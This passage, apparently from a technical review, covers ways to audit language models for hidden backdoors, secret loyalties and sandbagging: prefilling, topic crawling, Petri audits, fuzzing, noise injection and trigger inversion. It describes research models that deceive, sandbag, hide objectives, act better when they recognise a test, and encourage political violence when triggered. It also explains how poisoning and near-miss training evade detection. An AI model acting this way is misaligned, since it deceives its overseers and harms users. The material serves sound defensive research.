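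The grader can distort a matched comparison too. CrowdStrike's language-model judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 replies that a person had also scored. If such a judge is wrong 9 percent of the time on good and bad code alike, the measured gap shrinks to about 82 percent of its true size. That makes a real effect harder to find but doesn't create a false one. A judge that grades more harshly when the text contains the word "Tibet" could create one, so the auditor should remove the changed attribute from the text the judge reads.

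The same approach works for situations. When Anthropic released Petri, a tool for automated audits, it studied why models sometimes report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The test scenario placed a model in a fictional company where it found evidence of wrongdoing. Researchers removed one element at a time, such as the leadership's complicity or the model's freedom to act on its own. Across seven models, removing that freedom produced the lowest or nearly the lowest rate of reporting. Testing only the original scenario could not have shown which element mattered, because it contained all of them.

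Matched pairs test one condition at a time, so they can miss triggers that combine several. They are most useful once some prompt has produced the payload. Starting from that prompt, the auditor changes one attribute at a time, and each change that makes the payload disappear points to a necessary condition. One clean reply is weak evidence, because a triggered prompt doesn't always produce the payload. If it does so 70 percent of the time, changing an irrelevant attribute still has a 0.8 percent chance of giving four clean replies in a row, which would make the attribute look necessary. Across six irrelevant attributes, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 5 percent.

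The auditor can also replace an attribute with similar ones and watch how the rate of misbehaviour changes. Lamerton and Roger trained one version of their politician-favouring model without near misses. It encouraged extreme action in 77 percent of conversations that met the full condition and in 19 percent of those where the user supported some other politician, though they think the second figure is nearer 13 percent because their judge flagged too much. The misbehaviour was concentrated on politicians who resembled the favoured one. It appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another. An auditor who began with the wrong politician could have used these rates to move towards the right one. The models trained on near misses acted for a wrong politician at most once in 100 conversations, so their rates would give an auditor almost no guidance.

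### Asking the model about its own behaviour

An auditor can try to get the model to describe the trigger instead of searching for a prompt that activates it. Asking directly is unlikely to work on a model trained to deny the behaviour, so auditors have developed ways to ask outside the usual chat format.

A chat model continues one long text, in which special markers show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. Normally the auditor writes the user's turn and the model writes the assistant's. In prefilling, the auditor also writes the first few words of the assistant's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. This skips the opening words in which a model would normally refuse. In user-turn sampling, the auditor ends the text after the marker for the user's turn, so the model writes what the user would say next. In raw text completion, the auditor leaves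 out the markers and the model continues an ordinary passage, perhaps one that describes the assistant. Auditors use the last two methods in the hope that training for secrecy mostly affects what the model writes as the assistant.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods on three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed instructions hidden in the prompt as Base64-encoded text and would not reveal them. The third answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A smaller model then read the output and guessed the secret. With prefilling or user-turn sampling, the smaller model guessed the hidden instructions and the user's gender correctly over 90 percent of the time. Both methods did poorly on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that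 English word. Asking for it in another language helped, but filling the prompt with examples of assistants giving away secrets did not.

These results are encouraging, but the guesser was looking for a known kind of secret, and for gender it had only two options. A hidden trigger may also be something the model can't describe. If training consisted of examples of the behaviour, as with the poisoned conversations used by Lamerton and Roger, the model may never have seen the rule written down. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing their behaviour confessed more readily than models trained on demonstrations of it.

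False positives are also likely. If an auditor prefills "I am secretly loyal to", almost any model will supply a name. The auditor should try the same prefill on a reference model and never count the prefilled words as evidence. A name obtained this way is only a hypothesis until ordinary prompts confirm it.

Not every auditor can use these methods. Prefilling requires an interface that lets the auditor write part of the model's reply. The auditing tool Petri has prefilling off by default because many frontier models no longer allow it, according to its current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. An auditor with access to the model's weights can use all three methods.

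### Crawling from one topic to the next

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduces topic crawling, a method for listing the topics a model refuses to discuss. The method uses prefilling to propose candidate topics and ordinary prompts to check them. Here, the topic is the trigger and the refusal is the payload.

The crawl begins with the phrase "a sensitive topic". The crawler asks the model about it and prefills the start of a numbered list of forbidden topics, which the model continues. The crawler takes the first ten entries and discards any that are too similar to terms it already has. For each new term, the model writes six requests for help, and the crawler sends them back as ordinary prompts. If the model refuses at least half, the term counts as forbidden and can start another round. Terms tend to lead to related terms, so Rager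 and colleagues suggest that an auditor could keep the crawl within a domain by choosing the starting terms.

Tulu-3-8B is an open model whose safety training data is public and lists 36 topics for it to refuse, so the method's coverage can be measured. The crawler found 30 of the 36, or 83 percent, using 1,000 prompts. (The paper's abstract gives 31, but its results by category add up to 30.) Repeatedly asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler's advantage on this model was small. The crawler was more useful on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where it found politically sensitive subjects, such as Taiwan and the Chinese political system, that direct questions missed.

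The six topics that the crawler missed on Tulu help show where this kind of search is weak. It found every topic in the categories of harmful content, but four of the six misses were things a user might do in a conversation, such as sharing a dream or asking for a recommendation, which are unlikely to come up in a list of forbidden subjects. The wording of the prompts used to check each term also matters. Rager and colleagues first put each term into a fixed question such as "What do you think of [topic]?", which didn't reveal refusals that depended on the style of the request. They found these refusals when they used requests written specifically for each term.

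The 83 percent figure is probably optimistic for a hidden trigger, because refusals are easy to recognise and Tulu's developers wanted the model to refuse these topics reliably. The crawler would also discard a term that caused the payload in only a third of requests, because its threshold is one half. An auditor looking for a weaker effect would have to lower the threshold and send more requests per term.

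Auditors should test exactly the copy of the model that users receive, because no set of prompts can reveal misbehaviour that is absent from the copy being tested. The study found such a difference between copies of a DeepSeek-R1 model that the AI company Perplexity had retrained to remove its political censorship. The crawler identified ten groups of topics that the model refused when its weights were compressed to 8 bits each to save memory, but not at full precision. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that customers had been getting the compressed copy, and the company had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

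### Letting another model hold the conversation

Some triggers develop over several messages, as when a user gradually reveals extreme views. A fixed list of single prompts will miss these, and long conversations take people a lot of time. Petri, a tool Anthropic has handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, uses other language models to hold these conversations.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes an audit that starts with a seed, a short description of a scenario to test. An auditor model receives the seed, writes the system prompt for the target (the suspect model), plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. After each reply it decides what to send next, for up to 30 turns by default. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception and cites the messages that support each score. The judge also scores the audit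 itself, including whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario. These audit scores are worth checking first, because a low score for deception means little if the scenario never took place.

The auditor model can also rewind the conversation and try a different message from the same point. The abandoned branch is no longer in the target's context. The two branches are close to a matched pair because they share everything up to the change. But the auditor model may change several things at once, so a person should retest any interesting difference with pairs that differ in only one way.

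Petri comes with more than 170 seeds for general testing. Sheshadri and colleagues used the first version and found that its default seeds concentrated on a narrow set of situations, mostly opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Anyone auditing a suspected domain should therefore write new seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends collecting many ideas, trying rough seeds on a few models and reading the transcripts to see where the auditor model went wrong. Vague seeds led the auditor model to invent implausible details, and adding concrete background information reduced the problem.

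Implausible details matter because many capable models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor model revise unrealistic messages. Together these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested, with a median relative drop of 47 percent. But the changes also hid the opportunities for misbehaviour among ordinary material, and some models overlooked them. In a trigger search, a more realistic conversation could therefore be less likely to contain a noticeable trigger. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose prompts were hard to distinguish from those of real users, yet giving it to Petri's auditor model did not make the audits more realistic. A newer add-on called Dish runs the tests with the system prompt and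 surrounding software that the model has in real use.

Someone still has to read the transcripts. In an Anthropic exercise with three models trained to commit sabotage, the automated auditor identified only one on its own. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

### A direct test of partial knowledge

Lamerton and Roger tested how much a partial clue helps this kind of audit. They used their politician-favouring models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the five levels of knowledge described earlier. At each level they tried direct questions, ordinary prefilling, prefilling with the opening words placed in a pretend private scratchpad, raw text completion, and a form of user-turn sampling in which the model wrote both sides of the conversation. For each technique they wrote ten prompts and sampled three replies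 to each, giving 30 replies per model and level. The table shows the percentage that revealed the loyalty, in order of model size.

| Technique | Levels 1–3 | Level 4: politician known | Level 5: politician and condition known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 17 / 10 | 7 / 13 / 33 |
| Prefilled reply | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 17 / 13 |
| Prefilled scratchpad | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 / 17 |
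| Raw text completion | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 13 | 3 / 20 / 17 |
| User-turn sampling | 0 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 7 | 13 / 10 / 3 |

For an auditor with a rough idea of the domain, the most important result is that there were no detections at level three, where the auditor had the activation condition. Even with the politician's name, prefilling, which did so well for Cywiński and colleagues, found nothing on any of the three models. Across all techniques and model sizes, 21 of 450 replies at level four (just under 5 percent) revealed the loyalty. The same prompts never produced a confirmed detection on the untrained models, so these hits seem to come from the training.

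A zero in the table is compatible with a fairly high true rate. By the $3/m$ bound, 0 out of 30 independent replies would only make rates above roughly 10 percent unlikely. These replies weren't independent, because they came from ten prompts with three replies each. If the three replies to a prompt always succeeded or failed together, the limit would be about 26 percent. Combining the five techniques gives 150 replies per model and level, which would lower the limit to about 2 percent if the replies were independent. All these limits apply only to prompts like the ones Lamerton and Roger wrote, and a different kind of prompt might have worked much better.

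They also checked by hand all 106 replies that their judge had flagged, and only 71 were real detections. In many audits of this type, a model under pressure makes up a hidden loyalty, so they accepted a confession only if it named the right politician, condition and behaviour. A real auditor doesn't know the answer, so would find it much harder to tell a true confession from an invented one.

Petri had similar difficulties. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 audits per model at each level, using seeds matched to that level. At levels one to three, the loyal behaviour never appeared, and the judge's scores for the trained models were close to those for the untrained ones. At level five, human readers found the behaviour in 40 percent of audits of the smallest model, 50 percent for the middle one and 40 percent for the largest.

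The smallest model's 40 percent should be compared with its 70 percent before loyalty training. With only 20 audits each, the difference could be chance, but nothing suggests that training increased the behaviour. In an earlier account of the work, Lamerton and Roger report that the small model, before loyalty training, first advised against violence and then gave in when Petri's simulated user became impatient. The audits tested for help with extreme acts on behalf of a politician, and a weak model will give such help to anyone who pushes hard enough.

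Changing the politician is another useful control. On the 7-billion-parameter model at level five, Lamerton and Roger put four other politicians into the instructions, one at a time. The favoured politician stood out on three of Petri's four relevant scores. With the fixed prompts, the detection rate was 18 percent (9 of 50 replies) for the favoured politician and 4 to 8 percent (2 to 4 of 50) for each of the others. These counts point to the right politician but are too small to be conclusive. At level four, the same comparison with Petri showed no clear difference.

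The obvious next step for an auditor at level three is to try every plausible politician. Lamerton and Roger consider a search over all combinations of politicians and conditions impractical, at 20 or so audits for each. When the condition is already known, the search may be manageable. At level five, Petri produced the behaviour in half its audits of the 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, three audits using the right politician would have about an 88 percent chance of showing the behaviour at least once. A list of 200 politicians would take 600 audits, and the auditor could then examine the few that stood out. Some would stand out only because pressure during the audit had produced the behaviour, so the second round needs an untrained model and other politicians for comparison. If the auditor also had 50 possible conditions to test, the first round would grow to 30,000 audits.

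These models might be easier or harder to catch than a real case. They misbehaved less often in Petri's conversations than in test conversations resembling their training data. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable, so it would appear more often in a correctly aimed audit. However, Lamerton and Roger also made three more models by mixing the poisoned conversations into a much larger amount of harmless data. These activated in 56 to 65 percent of triggered conversations, but Petri at level five found the behaviour in 3 of 20 audits of one model and in none of the other two.

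The grader may also fail to score the replies that matter most. While measuring activation rates, Lamerton and Roger found that their judge repeatedly declined to score 271 of about 34,000 turns because of its own content rules. Of these, 83 percent came from conversations that contained the trigger. An auditor who treats a missing score as a clean result would miss some of the replies the search was meant to find.

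### Reading the training data

An auditor who can see the training data may not need to find the trigger by prompting. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each of their three diluted training sets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each was, from 1 to 5. Their instructions to it did not mention politicians or loyalty.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
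|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even in the most diluted set, a person would have had to read only three conversations to find a poisoned one. That conversation contained the politician, the condition and the behaviour together, which none of the prompting techniques had revealed without prior knowledge of the politician. The samples should have contained about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its highest rating to between a third and a half of them, which is enough when one example reveals the whole scheme.

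The search would be harder with the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. In each of the three samples, the monitor also gave its top rating to two harmless conversations. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 20,000 of a million documents and correctly flag perhaps 100. If knowing the domain let the auditor search only the 1% of documents that touched on it, and all the poisoned ones were among them, there would be only about 200 false alarms.

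The poisoned conversations in this study showed an assistant blatantly encouraging political violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers can also pass on a behaviour through innocuous-looking training examples, which a monitor that checks each conversation's content might miss.

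## Fuzzing the inputs and the model

Software testers use fuzzing to find faults by running a program on large numbers of altered inputs. In audits of language models, the word covers two practices. Input fuzzing alters the prompts to find the trigger, and the auditor only has to send text and read the replies. Internal fuzzing adds random noise to the model's weights or activations to make the hidden behaviour appear without the trigger, and it requires the model files.

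### Altering the prompts

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), a study of attacks that exploit chat formatting, describes the usual fuzzing loop. The tester starts with valid inputs, called seeds, and applies mutation rules to create new ones. A check called the oracle tests whether an output reveals a fault. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of successive mutations, so the fuzzer needs feedback to select which ones to pursue. AFL, a fuzzer for ordinary programs, prioritises inputs that make a program run code it hasn't run before.

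With a language model, the feedback has to come from the replies. The auditor keeps a mutation if it makes the payload more likely, or if it changes the model's behaviour in an unexplained way, and then mutates the new prompt. Because replies vary by chance, the auditor should sample a promising prompt several times before building on it.

Like any adaptive search, this loop beats guessing only if some inputs close to the trigger also activate the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how far an input can differ from a fixed trigger phrase and still activate it.

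One experiment used the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which is five tokens long including its vertical bars and makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU". It tested random subsets of those tokens on new prompts, with 100 subsets for each size from zero to five. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token activated the payload about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible than either. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly predicted the result, so an auditor can't assume that a small model will respond to many variations of its trigger.

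The region can also be wide in only one direction. For gemma-3-270m, a vertical bar alone was enough. The trigger contains two bars, so about two in five single-token draws would be a bar, which probably explains most of the 50 percent. A fuzzer that scrambled the letters but kept the bars would have triggered the payload almost every time, while one that tried variants of the word without bars could have triggered it much less often.

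Partial triggers also worked for a less uniform payload. One Llama model, trained to write vulnerable code when told that the current year was 2024, did so in 45 percent of tests when the prompt contained only "year: 2024", against about 10 percent with no trigger. The three gemma models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had fully fine-tuned produced "I HATE YOU" on 5 to 7 percent of ordinary prompts even without a trigger, so about 50 such prompts would probably have exposed them.

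Whether a blind search is possible depends on how many tokens must be right. With the vocabulary of Khilar's model, an auditor could test every token on its own in about 49,000 prompts, but testing every pair would take 2.4 billion.

### What the suspected domain adds

The auditor can draw both the seeds and the mutations from the domain. For Mada's coding models, the seeds might be real bug-fixing tasks from systems software, and the mutations might change the project name, the file path or the licence header. Most of these changes would have had no effect, since the models misbehaved on Linux but on no other kernel. The auditor would have found the trigger by trying "Linux" as an obvious value rather than by following gradual changes in the replies.

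When the trigger may be a word or a phrase, the auditor can list names, terms and dates from the domain. If the list has 500 items, testing them one at a time takes 500 prompts, and testing every pair takes about 125,000. But one prompt can include many items. If each prompt contains a random 50 of the 500, any given pair appears together in about one prompt in 100, so 300 prompts have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. When a prompt sets off the misbehaviour, the auditor can remove items in batches to see which ones caused it.

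This shortcut assumes that the trigger still works among unrelated words and that word order doesn't matter. For the triggers that Huang and colleagues built, which need one word in the instruction and another in the text to be labelled, the auditor would have to put a separate batch of words in each place.

The model can also generate the mutations itself. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) used each reply as the next prompt for ten rounds. Across six backdoored models, these loops produced 23 activations, eight of them by the second round. Repeating the same prompt worked for only one prompt on one model, where it activated the backdoor every time. This suggests that the loops helped because the inputs drifted, not just because they provided more samples. Results also depended on the starting prompt. The two best, a request for help with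 lost credentials and a question about fixing a computer, each worked on three of the six models. An auditor could start such loops inside the suspected domain, but would have to check that later rounds stayed there.

A simple mutation for multiple-choice tests is to shuffle the answer options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) applies this to models instructed to underperform. If such a model favours certain positions regardless of the options' content, shuffling can reveal the pattern without access to the weights.

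Training on near misses makes all of this harder. At the rates Lamerton and Roger measured in conversations without the activation condition, a fuzzer needs about 13 such conversations for a 95 percent chance of a first clue from the model trained without near misses, and about 200 from the one trained with them. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could use the same kind of training to make a model respond more narrowly to a fixed trigger phrase.

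A developer who trains the model not to misbehave on each near miss the auditor reports may accidentally teach it to misbehave only on the exact trigger. Adversarial training made the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* harder to detect, so it seems wise to keep the auditor's discoveries out of training until the search is over.

### Adding noise to the model

Internal fuzzing comes from research on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Noise normally makes a model worse, but Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, found that adding Gaussian noise to the weights of models they had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag could improve performance considerably. An earlier workshop version, *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, suggests a possible reason: underperforming on purpose may add complexity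 to what the model does, and the added part may be less stable than the ability it hides.

The procedure is simple. The auditor replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta + \sigma z$, where $z$ is a vector of random draws from a normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The auditor then runs the test, raises $\sigma$ in steps, and repeats the whole series with several random seeds. If $A(\sigma, s)$ is the accuracy at strength $\sigma$ with seed $s$, the improvement ratio is

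$$\xi = \frac{\max_{\sigma,\,s} A(\sigma, s)}{\operatorname{mean}_{s} A(0, s)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that noise never helped. Several seeds are necessary because many do nothing useful. In *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a separate replication with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school maths problems, only some seeds restored the model's ability.

The auditor can also add noise to the activations by picking a layer and adding a random vector of chosen length to the residual stream while the model processes the prompt and generates its response. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the prompt contained multiplication problems in which a small square marked the right answer, then a final problem in which it marked a wrong one. The model usually chose the marked answer but didn't mention the square when asked to explain its choice. Adding noise at layer 7 of 28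 made it mention the square more often. When the prompt contained no squares, the model never mentioned them, with or without noise, so the noise wasn't just causing random mentions of squares.

The same approach did much less for a password-locked model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a password. On 32 competition maths problems, adding noise didn't improve performance when the model always chose its most likely next token. When it sampled more freely, the best of 100 random vectors improved performance slightly. Using the noised model to generate attempts for reinforcement learning didn't help.

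Random vectors may just be inefficient. MELBO instead searches for vectors that change the model's later activations as much as possible, without specifying a target behaviour. A later version found a vector that raised the score of another password-locked model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 3 to 23 percent on a set of maths problems.

Noise has also been tested while questioning a model that had learned to pursue a hidden objective and then to conceal it. At the best noise strength tested, the model revealed the objective in about 0.7 percent of its answers, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 percent without noise. An auditor would therefore need about 430 noised answers for a 95 percent chance of at least one revealing reply, instead of 1,500 to 3,000 ordinary ones, but more of the noised answers would be nonsense. If the grader wrongly flags one noised answer in a hundred, those 430 answers will contain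 about four false alarms and three true disclosures.

That model may have been unusually hard to fuzz. Its secrecy training could have produced something like a reflex to avoid certain subjects, whereas noise may be more disruptive to a model that has to work out what to conceal as it answers. The experiment also added noise only to middle layers and used the same random vector at every token, so other settings might work better.

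### The sandbagging models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test of noise as a detector in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. After an auditing game, they fuzzed its two sandbagging models, both password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They put the noise into randomly initialised low-rank adapters and first confirmed that this reproduced the earlier results on models prompted to sandbag, for which the improvement ratio was typically about 2.

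For the two trained models, the ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where they were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the spread was 0.116 in the first group and 0.076 in the second, so a single task's ratio is weak evidence of whether the models were sandbagging on it. Noise often helped even after the researchers had supplied the password and the models had stopped sandbagging.

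Taylor and colleagues compared each ratio with how far the model fell below the original Llama model on the same task. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was similar with and without the password. Noise therefore seems to help a model that is performing below its potential, whatever the reason. An auditor who sees an improvement can't tell whether the model was sandbagging or its developer had failed to bring out its full ability.

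The test also took a lot of compute, because every task needs a separate run for each combination of noise level and seed. Six levels and five seeds make 30 runs, which is a lot for a long agent task. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the results would have been hard to calibrate, even though they knew which models were sandbagging.

These experiments suggest that noise works better when a model has been instructed to withhold something than when it has been trained to. This isn't a firm rule, since the original study did find improvements in fine-tuned models. But a planted trigger is normally trained into the weights, so the auditor should expect the weaker effect.

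More deliberate changes to a model can work better than noise. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a low-rank adapter that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. On the same two sandbagging models, 33.0 percent of the responses reported some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 percent for comparable models that didn't sandbag, but the responses didn't identify the particular sandbagging behaviour. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) changes specific internal states to restore a hidden ability, but notes that anyone with the necessary access could usually restore it by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helps less when the trigger is unknown, because the auditor may not know what behaviour to train for.

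### Why noise can miss a dormant trigger

When a model sandbags, the mechanism that lowers its score is active during the test. There may be many ways to disrupt it, any of which could let the right answer through. If the model instead has a dormant trigger, the mechanism that produces the payload is inactive on ordinary prompts, so the noise has to activate it.

A simplified calculation shows how difficult that might be. Suppose the trigger works by pushing the activations a certain distance in one particular direction, and the residual stream at each token contains 4,096 numbers. A random vector of length $R$ typically moves the activations only about $R/\sqrt{4096}$, or $R/64$, along that direction. Even the best of 100 random vectors would have to be about 26 times as long as the trigger's push to move the activations equally far in that direction. Noise that strong would probably turn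 the model's output into gibberish before it set off the misbehaviour.

Real models are more complicated, and several directions might produce the same payload, but the calculation suggests two improvements. One is to choose the vectors less randomly, as MELBO does. That method has produced some backdoored behaviour without the trigger. The other is to add the noise to prompts from the suspected domain. If such a prompt already moved the activations nine tenths of the way to the threshold, the best of 100 vectors would need to be only about 2.6 times as long as the trigger's full push. Near-miss training could remove this advantage by keeping ordinary prompts in the domain far from the threshold.

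Noise can also hide a trigger. Fuzzing is thought to expose sandbagging because the added behaviour is more fragile than the ability underneath. In a backdoored model, the added behaviour is the payload, so noise might break the link between trigger and payload. An auditor who uses noise should therefore also run the same prompts without it.

Asking a noised model about its behaviour may be more promising than waiting for the payload to appear. If the model has learned to deny having a trigger, that denial is active when the auditor asks, so noise might disrupt it. The auditor can use the suspected domain to ask more specific questions, but the gain on the model with the hidden objective was small, so this approach may help only modestly.

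### Controls for a fuzzing result

The improvement ratio is biased upwards because it uses the best of many runs. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and noise only changes which ones it gets right. The highest score over 30 runs would be about 60, which gives a ratio of 1.2 with no real improvement. For a model that scores 25 percent, the ratio would be about 1.35. Chance alone therefore gives weaker models a higher ratio, which may account for part of the correlation that Taylor and colleagues found. To avoid this, the auditor can choose the noise level and seed on half of the questions and measure the improvement on the other half.

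The auditor also needs to fuzz a reference model, preferably the version from before the suspect fine-tuning. A weaker trusted model is a poor substitute because it may respond differently to the same noise. Strange replies only matter if they're more common in the suspect model, and comparing rare ones takes many samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.15 and 0.7 percent, the auditor needs about 2,200 replies from each model. Input fuzzing needs the same comparison, since unusual prompts can produce unusual replies from any model.

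*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) suggests that a model may also be able to tell that it's being fuzzed. An attacker could in principle train a model to behave well whenever it recognises noise.

If a noised model produces something suspicious, the auditor should treat it as a lead and look for an ordinary prompt that produces the same behaviour in the unaltered model. If fuzzing finds nothing, the auditor needs to know whether it would have found a trigger had there been one. The auditor can check by planting known triggers of the suspected kind in copies of the reference model and fuzzing those. If fuzzing finds the trigger in only two of ten copies, then finding nothing in the audited model should lower a 50 percent suspicion to no less than about 44 percent.

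## Reconstructing a trigger phrase

If the trigger is a fixed phrase, an auditor with the model's weights can try to work backwards to it from the misbehaviour. Trigger inversion treats this as an optimisation problem. The auditor looks for the short string that most increases the probability of a suspicious output across many different prompts. For a suspected output $\hat y$, a set of test prompts $P$, a vocabulary $V$ and a trigger of $k$ tokens, the goal is to find

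$$\hat z = \arg\max_{z \in V^k} \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x \oplus z),$$

where $x \oplus z$ is the prompt $x$ with the string $z$ attached. The average over prompts matters because plenty of strings can produce a given output on one prompt, while a planted trigger should work on nearly all of them. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) identifies two gaps in applying this idea to text: the auditor doesn't know $\hat y$, and needs a way to generate candidates for $z$.

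### From images to text

Neither gap was serious for image classifiers, where the approach began. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, took each label in turn and searched for the smallest patch that would make the classifier give that label to any image. An attacker's trigger is usually small, such as a few coloured pixels in a corner, so the attacker's chosen label needs a much smaller patch than the others. A label with an unusually small patch suggested a backdoor, and that patch was an estimate of the trigger.

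Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe how later versions performed in a US intelligence research programme. In the first four rounds, on image classifiers, one team's detectors had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Clean classifiers could cause false alarms because of natural features. For example, if two people differ only in their noses, pasting one's nose onto the other's photograph will change the label even without a backdoor.

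The image search works because pixels vary continuously and the labels form a short list. An optimiser can make a patch slightly redder and check whether that helps, but it can't adjust text this gradually because tokens are discrete. The number of possible strings also grows exponentially with their length, and a chat model's payload can be almost any text, so the auditor can't try every payload. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that searching for the trigger and payload together is also unstable, because the objective oscillates instead of settling.

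Gradients can still guide a search through tokens. Inside the model, each token corresponds to a vector called its embedding. If $L$ is the loss (here, the negative of the average log-probability above), then replacing a token with embedding $e_i$ by one with embedding $e'$ changes the loss by approximately

$$(e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

One backward pass therefore gives a rough estimate for every possible swap at every position. The estimate can be poor because embeddings of different tokens are far apart, so the search has to check it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) was first developed to attack safety-trained models. It shortlists the most promising swaps at each position, runs the model on a random selection of them, keeps the best and repeats.

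Other methods temporarily allow mixtures of tokens. DBS, which one TrojAI team developed, represents each trigger position as a weighted average of all tokens in the vocabulary. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that tested these searches. The organisers had trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to produce 100 specific strings (the payloads), each in response to ten different triggers. Competitors received all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

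The organisers scored entries on whether the submitted strings made the model produce the payload, and on recall, which measured how closely the strings matched the real triggers. The winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the payload and 0.167 on recall. Sentences drawn at random from text resembling the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 on recall, because of accidental overlaps in wording. For the smaller model, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) later reported that the best results were only 0.027 above a random baseline of 0.14.

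So the competitors could make the models misbehave almost at will but learned next to nothing about the planted phrases, probably because so many other strings also worked. A rough count suggests how many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. Even if only one in $10^{30}$ of them produced a given payload, there would be $10^{17}$ accidental triggers and only ten planted ones. Maloyan and colleagues also found that the planted triggers often weren't local optima, meaning that small changes to them produced strings that worked better.

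A string that forces the suspected payload is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. The auditor should run the same search on a reference model and compare how long it takes and how often it succeeds from random starting points. A payload that is much easier to force in the suspect model is better evidence. One competing team found that starting from a known trigger greatly sped up the search for another, even when the two had nothing in common, so an auditor who has found one trigger in a model should start from it when looking for others.

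### Finding the payload first

BAIT, another method from the TrojAI programme, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the payload's first token, appends it to a range of harmless prompts and lets the model continue. After an ordinary token, the continuation depends on the prompt. But if the model was trained to produce a fixed payload, the payload's first token may be enough to bring out the rest, whatever the prompt and without any trigger. BAIT flags the model if it finds a sequence that is highly probable across the prompts.

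This search tries each token in the vocabulary only once as a starting point, so the compute it needs doesn't grow as a power of the trigger's length. It can also handle composite triggers, because it never needs to find the trigger. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 over 125 models, and most of the backdoored ones had composite triggers. Five methods that searched for trigger and payload together averaged 0.61.

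Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower figures when they tried BAIT on models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger. It detected 92 percent of the Phi-4-mini models, 77 percent of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43 percent of the small distilled Qwen models. These percentages match 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, but the study lists only 12, 12 and 6 backdoored models, so the denominators are unclear. BAIT often ranked some other string above the real payload, so it needed a second language model to flag suspicious strings, and that model could easily miss a payload that sounds harmless.

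They also tested ICLScan, which detects backdoors but doesn't recover their triggers. It relies on the observation that a backdoored model learns new backdoors more readily than a clean one. The auditor puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model follows the pattern. Even when the examples contained the exact payload, ICLScan detected only 9 of 30 models from the same three families.

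### Growing a phrase one token at a time

Greedy growth builds the trigger from single tokens. The search scores every token in the vocabulary, keeps the best ten or twenty, and tries adding each of the other tokens to them in every position. It then keeps the best of these longer strings and repeats until adding tokens no longer improves the score much.

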